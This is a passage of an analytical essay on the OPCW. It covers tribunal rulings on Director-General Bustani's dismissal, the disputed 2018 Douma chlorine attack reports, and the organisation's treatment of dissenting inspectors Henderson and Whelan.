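In practice the ruling did not put the states in that position. Bustani left office on the day of the vote, the Conference appointed a successor, and the tribunal's ruling a year later affected only how much the removal cost. This offers some comfort to anyone who fears that judges have taken control of executive heads away from the member states, but less to the executive heads themselves.

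The casenote also raises the broader concern that, on one reading, the tribunal moved towards judicial review of an organisation's political bodies. The judges had cancelled a vote of the Conference, the OPCW's highest organ, but only because the vote ended an individual's contract. Nothing in their reasoning would let a staff tribunal cancel the Conference's decisions on matters such as inspections in Syria or deadlines for destroying weapons.

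### How often others have used the judgment

Other tribunals have had few occasions to follow the ruling, since member states rarely vote to dismiss an executive head. Morgan-Foster (2026), in *Towards a universal law governing the international civil service*, a doctoral thesis by a lawyer at the International Court of Justice, lists the decisions in which other administrative tribunals have cited judgments of the ILO tribunal. One decision, from the tribunal of the Commonwealth Secretariat, cites Bustani's case, while an ILO judgment from 2012 has more than 30 citations. The Commonwealth decision also cites at least ten other ILO judgments, so Bustani's case may not have been central to it.

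The list covers only other tribunals, not the ILO tribunal's references to its own earlier rulings. The OPCW later lost a case at the same tribunal, brought by an inspector in the dispute over its report on the 2018 attack in Douma, Syria.

The ILO tribunal can treat senior officials differently when an organisation has written rules on dismissal, as a more recent case shows. Roberto Azevêdo left as head of the World Trade Organization in August 2020, a year before his term ended. His deputies had contracts until 30 September 2021, but Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, who took over in March 2021, told them that month that she would not keep them on. She offered to pay them until June.

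Two of the deputies, Yonov Frederick Agah of Nigeria and Karl Brauner of Germany, took the WTO to the tribunal to seek payment for the remaining three months. Kanth (2026) reported in *ILO tribunal rules against WTO in ex-DDGs contract dispute* that they won in February 2026, nearly five years after they received notice. The WTO had to pay each of them three months' salary, the full amount they had claimed.

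According to Kanth, the judges based this ruling on the WTO's staff regulations, which allow the Director-General to end a contract when the organisation's needs make it desirable. They accepted that Okonjo-Iweala had a valid ground and objected only to the WTO's refusal to pay the indemnity due on that ground. The WTO did not have to prove misconduct or convene an impartial panel.

The deputies' case differs from Bustani's partly because of their rank. They worked under the Director-General, who could reasonably want her own team, and no government had a vote on whether they stayed. It also mattered that the WTO had told its staff in writing, in advance, on what grounds it could end their contracts and what it would pay. The OPCW had made no such arrangement for its Director-General, so it had to invent a ground for dismissal when it wanted to remove him.

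### The contracts of later Directors-General

The judgment gave the OPCW an obvious reason to write down how a Director-General can be dismissed and which court would hear any dispute over the dismissal, but the organisation's published terms of appointment still cover neither.

The gap dates from Bustani's first year. The OPCW's *Terms of Appointment of the Director-General* (1997) records that he was appointed without a formal recommendation on his terms, and that some states saw "substantial anomalies" in the arrangements. The Conference told the Council to settle his salary, allowances, housing and benefits, and to keep them in line with those of other executive heads in the UN system, but did not mention dismissal.

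The Conference had another chance to deal with the subject in July 2002, when it adopted Pfirter's terms three months after dismissing Bustani and six days after he filed his complaint. Its decision lets the Director-General resign on six months' written notice but gives the organisation no matching right and does not mention a tribunal. Pfirter's contract therefore kept the imbalance that the Legal Adviser had pointed out in Bustani's.

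The 2003 ruling did not change these terms. When the Conference renewed Pfirter's appointment from July 2006, the OPCW authorised a contract on the July 2002 terms. It did the same for Fernando Arias of Spain when he took office in 2018 and when it renewed his appointment in 2021. The OPCW's *Appointment of the Next Director-General* (2025) uses the same formula for Sabrina Dallafior, whose term runs from 25 July 2026 to 24 July 2030.

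The Council may adjust the terms, but only to keep them in line with those of other UN executive heads or of the OPCW's own staff. It has used this power to adjust pay. In 2025, for example, the OPCW cited a January change to UN salaries. The Council might also be able to use the power to add a clause on the ILO tribunal. UNESCO, which belongs to the UN system, put such a clause into its Director-General's contract in 1999, so the Council could argue that a similar one would bring the OPCW into line.

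Dallafior therefore depends on the judgment itself for protection against a mid-term dismissal. If the Conference removed her without a hearing before an impartial body, she could complain directly to the tribunal in Geneva and cite a precedent against the same organisation involving almost the same contract. She would probably win, but the ruling would probably come after she had left office.

Member states could also use the contract to weaken that protection. The judges took Bustani's case partly because nothing in the OPCW's rules excluded the Director-General from their jurisdiction. A future contract could try to bar the Director-General from going to the tribunal, or allow dismissal on notice in return for a fixed payment. The tribunal might refuse to apply a clause that gave states the unrestricted power of dismissal it had condemned in 2003, but only if the contract still allowed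 the Director-General to bring a case.

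## What was disputed in the OPCW's report on the Douma attack?

In March 2019 the OPCW concluded that chlorine had probably been used as a weapon in Douma, a Syrian town where 43 people reportedly died on 7 April 2018. Two of its inspectors, Ian Henderson and Brendan Whelan, disagreed with parts of the evidence or with the way their managers had presented it. Bustani's case concerned pressure on the head of the organisation, while the Douma dispute was about whether pressure from governments had reached the people writing a technical report. Later OPCW work has answered most of the scientific objections, but some of the complaints about what the report left out are justified.

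### The attack and the air strikes

In April 2018, Douma was the last rebel-held part of eastern Ghouta, a besieged area outside Damascus. According to the OPCW's investigation (2023), talks between the rebel group Jaysh al-Islam and Russia, Syria's ally, broke down on 6 April, and heavy bombing resumed. Reports of a gas attack spread the next evening, and the rebels negotiated their surrender the following morning.

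The dispute centres on two yellow industrial gas cylinders, each about 1.4 metres long. One lay on the roof terrace of an apartment building, with its nozzle over a hole in the concrete. Most of the dead were on the floors below. The other lay on a bed in an uninhabited building about 400 metres away, under a hole in the roof. Syria denied any attack and accused Jaysh al-Islam of faking one.

The United States, Britain and France bombed two Syrian military sites on 14 April in response. All three were large contributors to the OPCW, and they acted on a conclusion that its inspectors had not yet tested. The inspectors entered Syria the same day but did not reach Douma until 21 April, partly because gunmen had fired on a reconnaissance party, and by then the dead had been buried.

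### The vote to let the OPCW name attackers

The inspectors belonged to the Fact-Finding Mission, which could establish whether chemical weapons had been used in Syria but not who had used them. A joint body of the UN and the OPCW had previously named attackers, but it closed in late 2017 after Russia vetoed its renewal. Britain and other states then took the question of naming attackers to the OPCW's Conference, where no state has a veto.

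On 27 June 2018 the Conference voted by 82 to 24 to have the Secretariat identify the perpetrators itself. The 82 votes were well over two-thirds of those cast, but came from only about 42% of the OPCW's 193 members.

Russia argued that the Conference had exceeded its powers, and in February 2022 it relied on that argument when it declined to give investigators information about Douma. The argument has some basis, because the convention does not mention a permanent team that names culprits. But paragraph 20 of Article VIII makes the Conference responsible for reviewing compliance, which it could hardly do if nobody were allowed to find out who had broken the treaty. The convention's verification annex also requires inspectors investigating an alleged attack to report anything that might identify the origin of the weapons. The new Investigation and Identification Team cannot convict anyone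 or declare a state in breach. It reports facts to help member states decide how to respond.

The team began work in June 2019, after the Fact-Finding Mission had finished its Douma investigation. The Mission's report therefore did not assign blame, as DW's *OPCW confirms chemical attack in Syria* (2019) explained.

### The two reports

The OPCW (2018) issued an interim report on 6 July with few findings. Laboratories had found no nerve agent in the samples, which was evidence against early claims about sarin. They had found "various chlorinated organic chemicals" in samples from both sites. The team was still working out the significance of these chemicals and how the cylinders had arrived.

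The OPCW's final *Report of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2019), published on 1 March, found "reasonable grounds" for believing that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, and identified the chemical as probably chlorine gas. The inspectors thought it "possible" that the gas had come from the two cylinders. Reasonable grounds, a much lower standard than criminal courts require, meant a reliable body of evidence, consistent with other information, that tended to show the event had happened.

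The team interviewed 39 people. Several hospital staff said their patients had suffered from smoke and dust and did not look like victims of a chemical attack, while others described patients who foamed at the mouth, struggled to breathe and smelled strongly. The final report set out both accounts without explaining why they differed. The 2023 investigators received what they considered reliable indications of threats against medical workers, but did not base any finding on them.

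### Did the cylinders fall from the air?

Henderson, a South African who had been one of the OPCW's first inspection team leaders, modelled the impacts himself with paid help from two universities. In a 15-page assessment that leaked in May 2019, he concluded that both cylinders were more likely placed by hand than dropped. This would support Syria's claim that rebels had staged the attack.

The final report did not mention his work. The OPCW later explained that it had considered the assessment, but that a finding about the cylinders being placed by hand "pointed at possible attribution", which the Mission's mandate did not allow. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the Mission had reported that falling cylinders could have caused the damage and could also have reported that one of the OPCW's own engineers disagreed.

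The Mission relied on three separate analyses by experts from different countries, who worked backwards from the damage to the speeds and angles that could have caused it. They concluded that the terrace cylinder had first hit the structure above the terrace. That impact slowed it, so it broke the concrete floor but did not fall through. They also concluded that the bedroom cylinder had landed flat on the roof, made a hole of 166 by 105 centimetres, struck the floor below and ended up on the bed.

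Russia sent the Secretariat a long list of objections, which the OPCW (2019) published in May with its answers. One objection was that the experts' calculations used impact speeds of 30 to 60 metres per second, which according to Russia implied a drop from only 45 to 180 metres. Syrian helicopters stayed above 2,000 metres over towns for safety, and Russia calculated that a cylinder falling from that height would hit the roof at about 200 metres per second and do far more damage.

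Russia's figures match the formula for the final speed of a fall without air resistance, √(2*gh*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *h* is the height. For 2,000 metres, it gives 198 metres per second. But a bulky cylinder with fins and a metal frame meets a lot of air resistance and eventually stops accelerating, so it could fall from 2,000 metres and land much more slowly than Russia assumed, especially if it fell on its side.

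The OPCW did not make this point. It replied that its experts had assumed neither a drop height nor an aircraft, because these were outside the mandate. This reply was probably correct, but it left an obvious question unanswered for almost four years.

Its answers on other points were better. Russia thought a mortar or artillery shell had made the hole in the terrace, and cited soot in the room below and marks on the walls. The Mission's experts had not found the fragment damage they would expect from a shell, and a witness said somebody had lit a fire in the room afterwards to get rid of the chemical. Russia also took traces of TNT in the bedroom as a sign of an explosion there. But laboratories had found TNT in 20 samples, which is unsurprising in a town that had been bombarded for weeks.

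To address the height question, the Investigation and Identification Team hired a specialist in falling objects and another in missile trajectories, neither of whom had worked on Douma before. It obtained simulations of almost 80,000 trajectories and commissioned two outside institutions to drop cylinders in trials. The team considered whether rebels could have launched the cylinders from the ground, thrown them from neighbouring buildings or carried them into place. It concluded that both cylinders had fallen from a helicopter.

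This work casts doubt on Henderson's conclusion, but outsiders can no longer check the most important physical evidence. Syria had promised to store the cylinders securely, then told the OPCW in July 2021 that they had been destroyed. It also refused to let the team visit the buildings.

### Did the symptoms fit chlorine?

Chlorine has a strong smell and stings the eyes and throat, so people usually try to escape it. At low or moderate doses, fluid takes hours to build up in the lungs. In the Douma videos, however, the victims seemed to have collapsed almost at once. Their bodies lay close together on floors and furniture, many with thick foam around the mouth.

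OPCW staff asked a group of toxicologists about this problem in June 2018. According to minutes that WikiLeaks published in December 2019, the toxicologists saw no correlation between the symptoms and exposure to chlorine. The final report lists consultations with toxicologists in September and October 2018 but none in June.

The inspectors acknowledged the difficulty. They wrote that the victims seemed to have collapsed very quickly, that many chemicals could explain what the videos showed, and that they could not link the symptoms to any one chemical. Their conclusion was cautious, but it is hard to see why they could not also have mentioned the June meeting. Readers would have wanted to know that the first specialists they asked had doubted chlorine.

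Russia also asked how one cylinder, leaking through a three-centimetre opening on a well-ventilated top floor, could have killed dozens of people who were mostly on lower floors. In 2019 the OPCW said it had not tried to connect the number of deaths with the amount of gas. The amount of gas is not really the difficulty. Sixty kilograms of chlorine, Russia's lower estimate for a full cylinder, makes about 20 cubic metres of pure gas. If mixed evenly, that would bring 20,000 cubic metres of air, perhaps four times the volume of a modest five-storey building, to 1,000 parts per million. People die within minutes at more than 400 parts per million.

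The 2023 team obtained two independent computer models of how the gas would have spread. Chlorine is 2.5 times heavier than air, so it would have poured through the hole and down the only staircase. According to the models, people on the third floor had about 20 seconds to get out and those on the second floor about a minute. After three minutes every floor had a lethal concentration.

Many residents had probably also moved towards the gas. Syrians had learned to go upstairs in a chemical attack because heavy gases sink into basements, but this time the gas came from the roof. Fernando Arias, the OPCW's Director-General, told the Security Council that both the basement and the upper floors "were lethal places to stay", according to UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*.

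A toxicologist who was new to the case reviewed anonymous accounts from 55 people and found them consistent with a sudden, very high dose. This largely answers the objection that chlorine could not have caused such a rapid collapse. Medical proof is still missing, and nobody has published an autopsy. The OPCW asked Syria in April 2018 for help in exhuming the bodies, but Syria replied with conditions, and the OPCW dropped the idea because so much time had passed.

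### What the trace chemicals show

Chlorine gas disappears within hours, so the inspectors looked for the compounds it leaves behind. Their 2019 conclusion depended mainly on two of them. Bornyl chloride can form in pine and other conifer wood, and trichlorophenol forms when chlorine reacts with phenol, which wood contains. The inspectors acknowledged that hydrochloric acid can also produce bornyl chloride and that household bleach can also produce trichlorophenol. They favoured chlorine gas partly because they saw no signs of bleach at either site.

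An inspector who had helped to write the first draft complained in an internal email of 22 June 2018 that a revised version described the levels of these compounds as "high". The inspector wrote that most were in the range of parts per billion, and some were as low as one or two. Whelan reportedly claimed in 2019 that the levels were no higher than on ordinary streets. If so, the compounds might have been normal pollution. Whitaker (2019), a British journalist and strong critic of people who deny the Syrian chemical attacks, pointed out in *Leaked OPCW documents* that Whelan had not supplied figures. The OPCW also published few figures, and its results mostly list the compounds the laboratories found without the amounts.

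A low concentration does not prove much either way, because it depends on how much phenol the material contained and what happened to the material in the two weeks or more before the inspectors took their samples. Comparing samples is more informative, and the OPCW did this in 2023. Concrete from near the terrace cylinder contained heavily chlorinated phenols, while concrete from across the street contained only lightly chlorinated ones. A control sample from 20 metres beyond the entrance had no reportable amount of either.

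One laboratory also exposed wood from the Douma samples to concentrated chlorine. The amount of trichlorophenol rose fivefold in some pieces and a hundredfold in others. The pieces with the fivefold rise must already have used up much more of their phenol, so they had been exposed to more concentrated gas. They came from floor level, where a heavy gas would collect.

The 2023 team relied most on tetrachlorophenol, because concentrated chlorine gas can produce it and no published study has found that bleach does. Laboratories detected it in a pillow cover and wall paint near the bedroom cylinder, and in concrete from the room under the terrace. The concrete is weaker evidence because an outsider collected it the day after the attack and it did not reach an OPCW laboratory until late July, although the team traced who had held it in between.

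The 2019 report also listed tetrachlorophenol in dust from the tunnel to the hospital, where nobody found a cylinder. Gas could have drifted there, since the tunnel entrance is about 50 metres from the apartment building and witnesses saw a yellow-green cloud nearby. But the dust also contained pesticides, so tetrachlorophenol may be weaker evidence of chlorine gas than the 2023 team suggested.

Russia fairly objected that two laboratories had analysed the same 33 environmental samples but, by its count, had reported the same chlorinated product in only one of them. The OPCW answered that it treated each laboratory's findings as factual, which does not explain the difference. Russia still accepted that there might have been chlorine on the cylinders, but argued that somebody had put the cylinders at the site.

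The chemistry cannot settle that argument by itself. It makes staging with bleach very unlikely, because the culprits would have had to apply different strengths in different places and guess which objects the inspectors would sample. But somebody who carried a full chlorine cylinder to a roof could also have opened it. The case against that possibility depends on the impact damage and the trajectories. The email's author was right that "high" was an exaggeration, and the final report did not use the word. But the claim that the compounds were only background pollution has not held up.

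### What disappeared between the drafts

Whelan wrote most of the first draft of the interim report. He lacked the training for field deployment, so he had worked from the team's base in Damascus and had not gone to Douma. In October 2019, using the name Alex, he told an invited panel in Brussels that the OPCW had manipulated the evidence to reach a conclusion fixed in advance. Bustani was on the panel.

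WikiLeaks then published the drafts. The first had 116 pages, the second 34 and the published version 26. Most of the difference was in the annexes, without which the versions had 30, 16 and 11 pages. The document's stated purpose also changed. One leaked draft, the OPCW's *Report on the Progress of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2018), opens by presenting the Mission's "findings and conclusions", whereas the published interim report presents only "an update on the work".

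Whitaker compared the versions paragraph by paragraph. The final report restored much of the missing material, including the chemistry of the wood samples and the witnesses' accounts. It also included the discussions of symptoms and of the cylinders' paths, in a different form, after the OPCW had consulted outside experts. It left out one passage describing how gas from the roof could have spread down the staircase, which would have helped the case for a chlorine attack. Managers who wanted to slant the report towards that conclusion would have had good reason to keep the passage.

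The email of 22 June to the Director-General's chief of cabinet, Robert Fairweather, shows that the complaints had some substance. The managers' draft called it "likely" that the cylinders had released the chemical, but the email's author thought there was "insufficient evidence to affirm this". The final report changed "likely" to "possible" and adopted the author's more accurate phrase for the chemical.

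The inspectors had less success with the levels. On 5 July, the day before publication, the team leader, Sami Barrek, removed a sentence that seems to have described them as traces. A colleague asked whether he was removing it "against the recommendations of the team". Barrek replied that most of the team supported him and that he could decide alone anyway. Another colleague proposed a compromise that mentioned "trace levels", and called the argument "a political wordsmithing situation, not purely technical". The published text omitted the phrase and said only that work on the results was continuing.

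These exchanges do not amount to fraud. According to the OPCW, Whelan and the other drafters agreed in writing to the version it published. Whelan's supporters also overstated what his draft contained. He reportedly said it described a "non chemical-related event", but it mentioned this only as one possibility. The better-founded complaint is that the final report omitted both Henderson's assessment and the toxicologists' doubts. Readers learned of both from leaks, which made ordinary disagreement look like a secret. The OPCW later censured both inspectors for breaching confidentiality, and the ILO tribunal awarded Whelan damages over the way the OPCW had censured him.

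Outside critics also made procedural claims. *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW fact-finding mission* argued that the convention required a final report within 30 days of the inspectors' return and did not let the Director-General interfere. That deadline probably did not apply, because the Mission worked under decisions of the Executive Council and terms agreed with Syria. The note also records that the Council voted down a proposal for all members of the team to brief it in March 2019. A briefing could have revealed the disagreements two months before the first leak.

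### The helicopter finding

On 27 January 2023, the Investigation and Identification Team reported reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force Mi-8/17 helicopter had dropped both cylinders between 19:10 and 19:40. The helicopter had flown from Dumayr airbase under the control of the Tiger Forces, an elite Syrian unit. According to Arab News' *Watchdog blames Syria’s air force for deadly chlorine attack*, the team also found that the cylinders had been modified and filled at the base.

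The team had 66 witness statements, data on 70 samples and more than 19,000 files, and used ten outside experts. Flight observers had recorded 28 take-offs by helicopters of this type the day before the attack. The team authenticated a video showing frost on the terrace cylinder about an hour after the attack. Such frost forms when liquefied gas escapes quickly. The team asked Syria and Russia for evidence of staging but received nothing it could corroborate.

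The finding uses the same "reasonable grounds" standard as the 2019 report, and the team never entered Douma, so it would be worth testing again now that investigators can work in Syria. President Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024, and since March 2025 OPCW staff have visited more than 20 suspected chemical weapons sites, interviewed former weapons experts and received over 50,000 pages of documents. *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria* (Whitaker, 2026), an overview of this work and of the Douma dispute, reports no new evidence about the Douma attack itself.

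### Pressure from Russia and the United States

In April 2018, around the time the inspectors left for Syria, the Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence officers trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a car park next to its headquarters. The OPCW was also investigating the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England, so the officers may not have been interested in Douma. A day later Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, quoted from a confidential laboratory report on the Skripal case. He suggested that the poison was a substance that Western armies had used, but the laboratory had found that substance in a control sample.

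Whitaker also suspects that Russia saw Henderson's assessment before it leaked, because Russia's April 2019 objections closely resembled it. This is possible, but Russian engineers looking at the same photographs could have reached similar conclusions.

Whelan alleges that American officials met members of the team in July 2018 and tried to persuade them that Syria had used chlorine. The United States had already bombed Syria on that basis, so it had an obvious interest in the team's conclusion. Whether the meeting went beyond argument into instruction, a distinction the UN draws, depends on what the Americans showed the inspectors and how hard they pressed.

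As president of the Security Council, Russia invited Bustani to speak about Douma on 5 October 2020. Western members objected that he had left the OPCW 16 years before the attack and had no direct knowledge of it. The invitation needed nine votes from the Council's 15 members and received three, from China, Russia and South Africa. Belgium, Britain, Estonia, France, Germany and the United States voted against, and the other six abstained.

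The objection to Bustani as a witness was reasonable, although he had at least seen Whelan's documents in Brussels. The vote achieved little, because the Russian ambassador then read out Bustani's statement, in which Bustani asked Arias to listen to the inspectors who disagreed.

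## How did the OPCW treat the inspectors who disagreed?

By October 2020, when Bustani asked Arias to listen to the inspectors who disagreed about Douma, the OPCW had already censured both of them for breaching confidentiality. About five years later the ILO Administrative Tribunal cancelled the decision against Brendan Whelan because the OPCW had disciplined him unfairly. The tribunal did not rule on whether he was right about the attack.

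The ban on taking instructions from governments is little help when two officials examine the same evidence and disagree. On Douma, the team leader and the managers above him decided what the organisation would publish. Arias said that staff had expressed "diverse views" and that the Secretariat had considered them all. Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious*, an online book by Brian Whitaker, points out that outsiders could not tell how the OPCW had turned those views into a single official one. Whitaker accepts the OPCW's findings on Douma, so he had no motive to exaggerate the problem.

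The secrecy is partly meant to protect independence. The OPCW keeps witnesses anonymous for their safety and does not name its outside experts, so that nobody can put pressure on them. Staff may not give talks or write about their work without permission. They may discuss a case only with colleagues who need to know, and the duty of secrecy continues after they leave. These rules make it harder for a government to pressure a toxicologist. But they also mean that an inspector who believes managers have misused the evidence cannot lawfully tell anyone outside the organisation, and that readers cannot easily distinguish an ordinary scientific disagreement from a cover-up.

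### How Henderson produced his assessment

The Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, which disputed reports of chemical attacks by the Syrian government, published Ian Henderson's engineering assessment on its website in mid-May 2019. Al-Bab reports that two days later the OPCW suspended Henderson, whose contract was already about to end, and had him escorted out of its headquarters.

The fullest account of how Henderson produced the document is the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), which calls him "Inspector A" and Whelan "Inspector B". Henderson had left the OPCW in 2005 and returned at a lower grade in 2016. He worked at the Fact-Finding Mission's command post in Damascus and helped the mission take measurements and process the cylinders, though he was not formally a member of it. Later, his job was to list the confidential information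 about the cylinders and work out what further studies would require.

In July 2018 Henderson approached companies about an engineering study without permission, and the team leader told him to stop contacting outsiders. In August he engaged university professors anyway and led them to believe the OPCW was officially employing them. A month later he obtained written approval from a senior official who did not know about the team leader's instruction. He promised to share only open-source material, but the USB drive he gave the professors contained documents and images classified "Highly Protected", the OPCW's highest level. He wrote to them from a private email account, met them abroad twice while on leave, and showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it.

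Henderson did not give the investigators his side. If their account is accurate, a procedure for dissent should not excuse his misleading the professors or handing over protected files. But the report gives no reason for the team leader's instruction and mentions no way for Henderson to contest it. He also had no access to the work of the three experts the Mission consulted in late 2018, so he could not compare their calculations with his own.

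According to Whitaker, the OPCW told Henderson to pass his document to the new Investigation and Identification Team, which began work three months after the final report came out. His objection therefore could not reach an official reader in time to affect the report.

### An inquiry into the leak

Arias opened the inquiry in July 2019 under the OPCW's confidentiality policy, which the Conference had approved, and put his deputy in charge. The deputy told member states that two experienced outside investigators had assisted (OPCW, 2020). The investigators interviewed 29 people, including current and former staff, searched email records and examined the USB drive.

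The investigation lacked testimony from its two most important witnesses, Henderson and Whelan, who the OPCW said had "refused to cooperate" despite a duty to do so. The OPCW had offered to bring each of them to The Hague at its own expense to read and comment on the draft report. Henderson did not respond, and Whelan set conditions that the OPCW considered incompatible with its procedures. Whitaker adds that the OPCW had also invited both men for interviews. Henderson declined, while Whelan replied with questions and demands about the investigation's procedure and scope. Although an organisation cannot let a suspect dictate how it investigates him, someone accused of misconduct can reasonably ask what the investigation covers before he answers questions.

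The inquiry was supposed to establish who had mishandled confidential information. It did not examine whether managers had dealt fairly with the inspectors' objections, or why the final report on Douma left them out. In their report, the investigators nevertheless described Henderson's assessment as a personal document that was based on "incomplete confidential information" and that others had used to attack the OPCW's credibility.

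Arias was also badly placed to oversee the case. Whelan had complained to him in writing about the Douma report months before the inquiry began. Arias then opened the inquiry, chose the person who led it, received the findings and imposed the penalty. The outside investigators gave some protection against bias, but the deputy who led them worked for Arias.

### What the inquiry found

The February 2020 report concluded that both inspectors had disclosed confidential information to people who did not need it. It called the breaches "deliberate and premeditated" and treated them as serious. It found too little evidence that either man had passed the assessment to the website, so the source of the leak that prompted the inquiry remained unidentified.

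The case against Henderson rested on specific acts, above all the files on the USB drive. The published case against Whelan was weaker. The inquiry found that after his contract expired in August 2018, he continued to approach OPCW staff about Highly Protected information, including some who had no need to know it. But it also cited against him a letter to the Director-General and an attempt in August 2019 to persuade colleagues to join his "campaign". It concluded that he had shown he wanted continued influence over the investigation. An official with a genuine complaint about a report would probably also write to the Director-General, seek colleagues' support and want to influence the investigation.

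The OPCW's best argument was that the Mission did most of its analysis in the seven months after Henderson and Whelan had stopped working on the case, and that neither man had seen the later laboratory results and expert studies. This is a good reason to doubt their verdict on the final report as a whole, but not to dismiss a complaint that the report omitted something they had seen for themselves, such as the toxicologists' doubts in June 2018.

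Arias presented the findings to member states on 6 February 2020. He said that Inspectors A and B were "not whistleblowers" but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views, and he called their conclusions "erroneous, uninformed, and wrong". In effect, he combined the question of whether the inspectors were right with the question of whether they had acted properly. An employee can report a concern in good faith and be wrong, or have a sound scientific point and break the rules in pursuing it. Rules that protect whistleblowers are of little use if they cover only those who later prove to be right. Arias would also normally have the final say on any internal appeal, and his words made it difficult for him to consider one with an open mind.

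The OPCW censured both men. Whelan writes that it also barred him for life from working there again. The ban mattered for a chemist who had already returned to the OPCW once, and it is one of the few penalties an organisation can impose on former staff.

The OPCW then announced compulsory confidentiality training for all staff, with a yearly declaration that they understood their obligations. It began comparing its secrecy rules with those of six other organisations and considered adding new duties to its code of conduct. All these measures were meant to prevent leaks, and none gave inspectors a better way to register disagreement.

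In April 2020, Syria's Permanent Mission to the OPCW sent the Secretariat written questions about Arias's briefing (*Note Verbal*, 2020). Syria was by then under investigation for the attack and stood to benefit from evidence that the inspectors were divided. Staff may have expected this kind of interest from governments. Consortium News' *OPCW Execs Praised Whistleblower & Criticized Syria Cover-up, Leaks Reveal* (2020), an article that strongly supports Whelan, reports that one senior official feared that raising the alarm would help the "Russian narrative". If so, a government can discourage dissent without contacting anyone, because officials expect it to exploit what they say.

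### Whelan's letters to the Director-General

Whelan says he tried to raise his concerns privately for months before the leak. His account is partisan, but some of it draws on correspondence that the OPCW itself gave to the tribunal.

Whelan first wrote to Arias in March 2019, after the final report appeared, and at first received no reply. In April he asked a senior director to arrange a private meeting and offered to fly to the Netherlands. The chief of cabinet, who controlled access to Arias, answered that protocol made a meeting difficult, but that Whelan could post another letter and a meeting might follow, depending on its contents. According to Whelan, this official had been France's representative to the OPCW when France joined the air strikes of April 2018. Whelan saw a conflict of interest in having to go through him. The concern is reasonable even if the chief of cabinet acted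 properly, because the complaint was about a report that supported the French government's reasons for the strikes.

Arias replied by letter on 7 June, after the leak. By Whelan's account, Arias addressed none of his points and reminded him of the secrecy agreement he had signed. In August Whelan emailed two officials who had gone with him to Germany in June 2018 to consult the toxicologists, and asked them to help bring the matter to Arias. They forwarded the email to the chief of cabinet, who told them that Arias's instructions were "to not engage with this person". On the same day the OPCW told Whelan that he was a suspect in the leak.

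The August instruction may have been innocent, because the inquiry had opened the month before and an organisation would normally tell its staff not to discuss a case with a suspect. The inquiry does not explain why Arias took until June to answer the March and April letters, since nobody had leaked anything when they arrived.

The letters later became part of the case against Whelan. *Highly Protected* (Maté, 2026), an article by a journalist who has long argued that the OPCW covered up the truth about Douma, quotes the OPCW as complaining to the tribunal that the letters contained detailed, highly classified information from toxicology experts. The OPCW may have objected to how Whelan kept or sent the information after he had left. But the letters went to the head of the organisation that owned the information, and the second followed advice from the head's office to put the complaint in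 writing.

### The tribunal's ruling for Whelan

The ruling is Judgment No. 5122, according to the link in Transcend Media Service's *Highly Protected* (2026), a reprint of Maté's article. The tribunal issued it in late 2025, but it got little attention until Maté published an article by Whelan about it on 30 April 2026.

In *Whistleblower Vindicated*, Kevork Almassian, a Syrian political analyst who sympathises with Whelan, writes that the judges' order set aside the OPCW's 2020 and 2022 decisions against Whelan and awarded him €20,000 in moral damages and €2,000 in costs. According to Almassian, the judges found that the OPCW had punished Whelan without properly informing him of the charges or giving him due process. The 2022 decision was probably the rejection of Whelan's internal appeal.

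The change in the accusations may help explain the finding about the charges. In August 2019 the OPCW told Whelan that he was suspected of leaking Henderson's assessment. Six months later its report found that accusation unproven, but found him guilty of disclosing other information to other people. If Whelan had been preparing to show that he had not sent the document to a website, he would not necessarily have prepared to defend his conversations with former colleagues.

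The tribunal judged how the OPCW had disciplined one former employee, Whelan. Almassian and Whitaker disagree about almost everything else concerning Douma, but both say the tribunal did not decide what had happened there. The judges therefore neither confirmed nor rejected Whelan's claims about the evidence. A finding that the OPCW used an unfair procedure also does not establish that he kept its secrets. Henderson was not a party to the case, so the order does not cancel his censure.

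Whelan, who is a party to the wider dispute, says the ruling corrected "a single wrongdoing" in a larger deception. He considers what the OPCW disclosed while defending itself more important, including the instruction not to engage with him and its statement that the toxicologists' information "was not included in the Final Report". Maté presents that statement as an admission that the OPCW concealed evidence against a chlorine attack.

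The statement proves less than Maté suggests. Anyone who had read the final report and the leaked minutes already knew that the report omitted the first group of toxicologists. The OPCW usefully confirmed that the classified information existed by referring to it in its pleadings, but did not say why it had left the information out. The omission may have been a deliberate cover-up, or managers may have decided that the later consultations had replaced the earlier one. Maté is right that the OPCW should explain this to readers, but his own explanation is still a guess.

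Whitaker is equally committed to the other side. He describes Whelan as a "disaffected former weapons inspector" and stresses that the award was far below the €350,000 Whelan had first sought. He is right that the case was decided on disciplinary procedure, but the size of the award is a poor measure of how serious the flaws were. Bustani undoubtedly won his case, yet the tribunal gave him only 5% of the moral damages he had asked for, while Whelan received about 6% of the sum he first sought.

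Whitaker also believes the tribunal wanted the OPCW to withdraw its investigation report, which was still on the organisation's website when he wrote in 2026. Maté and Almassian mention only the disciplinary decisions. If the order covered only those decisions, the OPCW could comply and keep publishing a report that calls Whelan's conduct deliberate and serious. Readers of that report would not learn that judges had cancelled the punishment based on it.

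### Zambon v. WHO

Whelan, who had been accused, won his case. Francesco Zambon, a World Health Organization (WHO) official who had made accusations himself, had much less success at the same tribunal.

Zambon wrote a report on how Italy handled the first months of COVID-19. The WHO published it in May 2020 and withdrew it the next day, according to Transparency International's *UN agencies are failing whistleblowers*. Zambon had found that Italy's pandemic plan dated from 2006. He alleged that a WHO Assistant Director-General pressed him to write that Italy had updated it in 2016, and that he refused. He said the WHO then demoted and isolated him.

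Six campaign groups supported Zambon before the tribunal, arguing in the Whistleblowing International Network's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2023) that the WHO had misread its own definitions of whistleblower and retaliation. The WHO's internal appeal board had partly agreed with him. It thought he was probably entitled to protection and recommended compensation, but its recommendations did not prevail.

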